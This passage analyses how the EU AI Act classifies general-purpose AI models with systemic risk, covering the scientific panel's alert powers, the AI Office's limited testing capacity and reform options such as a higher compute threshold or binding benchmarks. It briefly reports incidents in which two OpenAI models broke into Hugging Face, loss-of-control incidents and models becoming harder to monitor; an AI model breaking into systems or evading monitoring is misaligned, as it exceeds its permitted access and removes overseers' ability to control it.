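The scientific panel has the clearest mandate to help develop an evaluation test, but it started work only in 2026. The Commission took applications between June and September 2025 and announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 68, the panel's tasks include advising on which models have systemic risk and helping to develop tools for evaluating capabilities, including benchmarks.

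The European Commission selected the panel's members for expertise in fields such as capability evaluation and compute measurement. They include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal to combine several benchmarks into one score, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who worked on ADeLe, the rival method that first rates the difficulty of the questions. The panel could therefore compare the two approaches with direct knowledge of both.

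The panel has so far also had more urgent matters to consider. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, on whether people can still monitor what models do, and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must include the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The alert does not change the model's classification, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can then request information, evaluate the model, ask for measures to reduce the risk, or designate the model as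 having systemic risk.

Because Article 51 includes the evaluation route, the panel could use it even though the Commission has not defined a method. If a model below the compute threshold matched the leading models on public benchmarks, the panel could argue in an alert that the model has high-impact capabilities. To make the argument convincing, the panel would have to explain which models it considers the most advanced, which benchmarks it used and how close the scores were. The Commission could ignore this reasoning and decide under Annex XIII, but it would have an expert interpretation of Article 3(64) to accept or reject. The Commission mentions no alert on its page about the panel, which it last updated on 5 November.

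However, the panel cannot itself demand documents from a provider. At least a third of its members (20 of the 60) must authorise a rapporteur to ask the Commission to request them. The rapporteur must show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and the AI Office may refuse it. Published test results might be enough for an alert about a model that anyone can use, but the panel would depend heavily on the Office for evidence about a model that a company uses only internally.

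### Testing by the AI Office

Article 92 also allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself and to obtain access for that purpose. This power has been in force since 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese-language news report).

The European Commission reserves this power for cases that dialogue does not resolve, so it seems to have in mind providers that already have duties and may not be fulfilling them. Testing an unclassified model to see whether it belongs in the class would be a different use. A qualified alert would give the Commission a firmer basis for such a test, since an alert can lead to both an evaluation and a designation. Members of the panel may carry out the evaluation.

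The AI Office has few people for such work. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, far fewer than the 160 that Pour Demain recommends. A small team can run ordinary benchmarks on a few borderline models, but it would have much more trouble keeping a set of legally binding tests secret and up to date while also supervising the companies at the frontier. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted in October that the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

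The European AI Office is getting outside help. The European Commission has invited companies to bid for technical assistance on AI safety, including the safety and security of AI agents. The Office has also opened registration for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is also listed as a member of the panel, now advises the Office on matters including model testing and evaluation.

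Most of this work serves safety testing under Article 55 rather than classification under Article 51. A good test of what an agent can do on its own would also help the Commission assess a model's autonomy under criterion (e) of Annex XIII. But a test of whether an agent behaves safely would not show how its capabilities compare with those of the most advanced models.

Getting information from providers has also been difficult. In March 2026 an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, criticised the EU for learning of it from a company blog post, as 高 reports.

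Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern how the companies manage risk. Few dispute that their best models are among the most advanced, so the incidents give the Commission little reason to develop the evaluation route.

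Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, for example on compute and evaluation results. Classification depends on the same declarations, and they would still need checking if test scores replaced compute.

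### A higher compute threshold

The simplest reform would be to raise the threshold in Article 51(2). *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for raising it to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025. It argued that the current threshold covers a broader range of less capable models than lawmakers intended.

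With this change, the law would no longer presume that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so its provider could stop complying with the extra duties unless the Commission designated the model. If the provider releases the model openly, it could also regain the open-source exemption.

The main objection to raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is that the presumption would miss more models that are strong for their compute. Capable models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could then be classified only through designation or an evaluation. Without a method for the evaluation test, raising the threshold would mostly leave more cases to the Commission's discretion.

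### An optional capability test

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* also argues that capability evaluations are the best measure of a model and should become the preferred approach as methods improve. For now, it proposes them only as an optional alternative to compute.

A provider can already contest its classification with low scores, but a standard test could tell it in advance which results would be enough.

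The submission compares its proposal to a rule in a draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under this rule, a provider could skip some safety work on a modified version of a model it had already assessed. Among other conditions, the modified version could not score higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The submission considered this too strict and wanted to compare results across a majority of relevant categories instead. It suggested six:

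- general reasoning;
- scientific and mathematical reasoning;
- spatial understanding;
- reasoning over long texts;
- autonomy, planning and tool use;
- advanced software engineering.

A majority of six is four, so a modified model could be much better than the original at software engineering and autonomous work, both useful for cyberattacks, and still count as no more capable.

Letting providers choose the test creates a larger problem, because each would choose the one that keeps its model out of the class. A provider would cite low compute for an efficient, highly capable model and low scores for a large but mediocre one.

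The submission makes a stronger case against a rule then under discussion, which would have added the compute used for a modification to that of the original model. If the original was just below the threshold, a developer might avoid even a minor safety improvement for fear of crossing it. A capability test would not discourage such improvements unless they also raised the model's scores. The final guidelines use the one-third rule for other companies' modifications but count all of a provider's own later training, so providers still have some incentive to avoid small improvements.

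### Binding benchmarks

The Commission could instead adopt a delegated act that names the benchmarks, the test conditions and a cut-off score. A provider would then have to test any model that might reach the cut-off, regardless of training compute, and notify the Commission if the model reached it. This would cover high-scoring models below the compute threshold without the Commission having to notice and designate each one.

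The main objection to classifying models by evaluation is that it gives providers less legal certainty. A provider can calculate its compute before it starts training, but can only forecast its scores. The tests may also become outdated faster than the law can be changed. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended revising the benchmarks and cut-off every six months. Under Article 97, Parliament and Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three, so a revision could take effect six months after it was adopted.

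The choice of reform matters a lot for models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the compute threshold but has modest scores, and DeepSeek-V3, which is below the threshold but scores much higher. The table is based on the assumption that any capability test would use GPT-4o's score as its cut-off, and it does not account for the transition period for older models.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
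|---|---|---|
| Present practice | In the class, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |
| Provider chooses between compute and a capability test | Outside, if the provider chooses the capability test | Outside, if the provider chooses compute |
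| Binding benchmarks in addition to the compute presumption | In the class, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | In the class |
| Binding benchmarks instead of the compute presumption | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | In the class |

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks, but removing the compute presumption would almost certainly require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.
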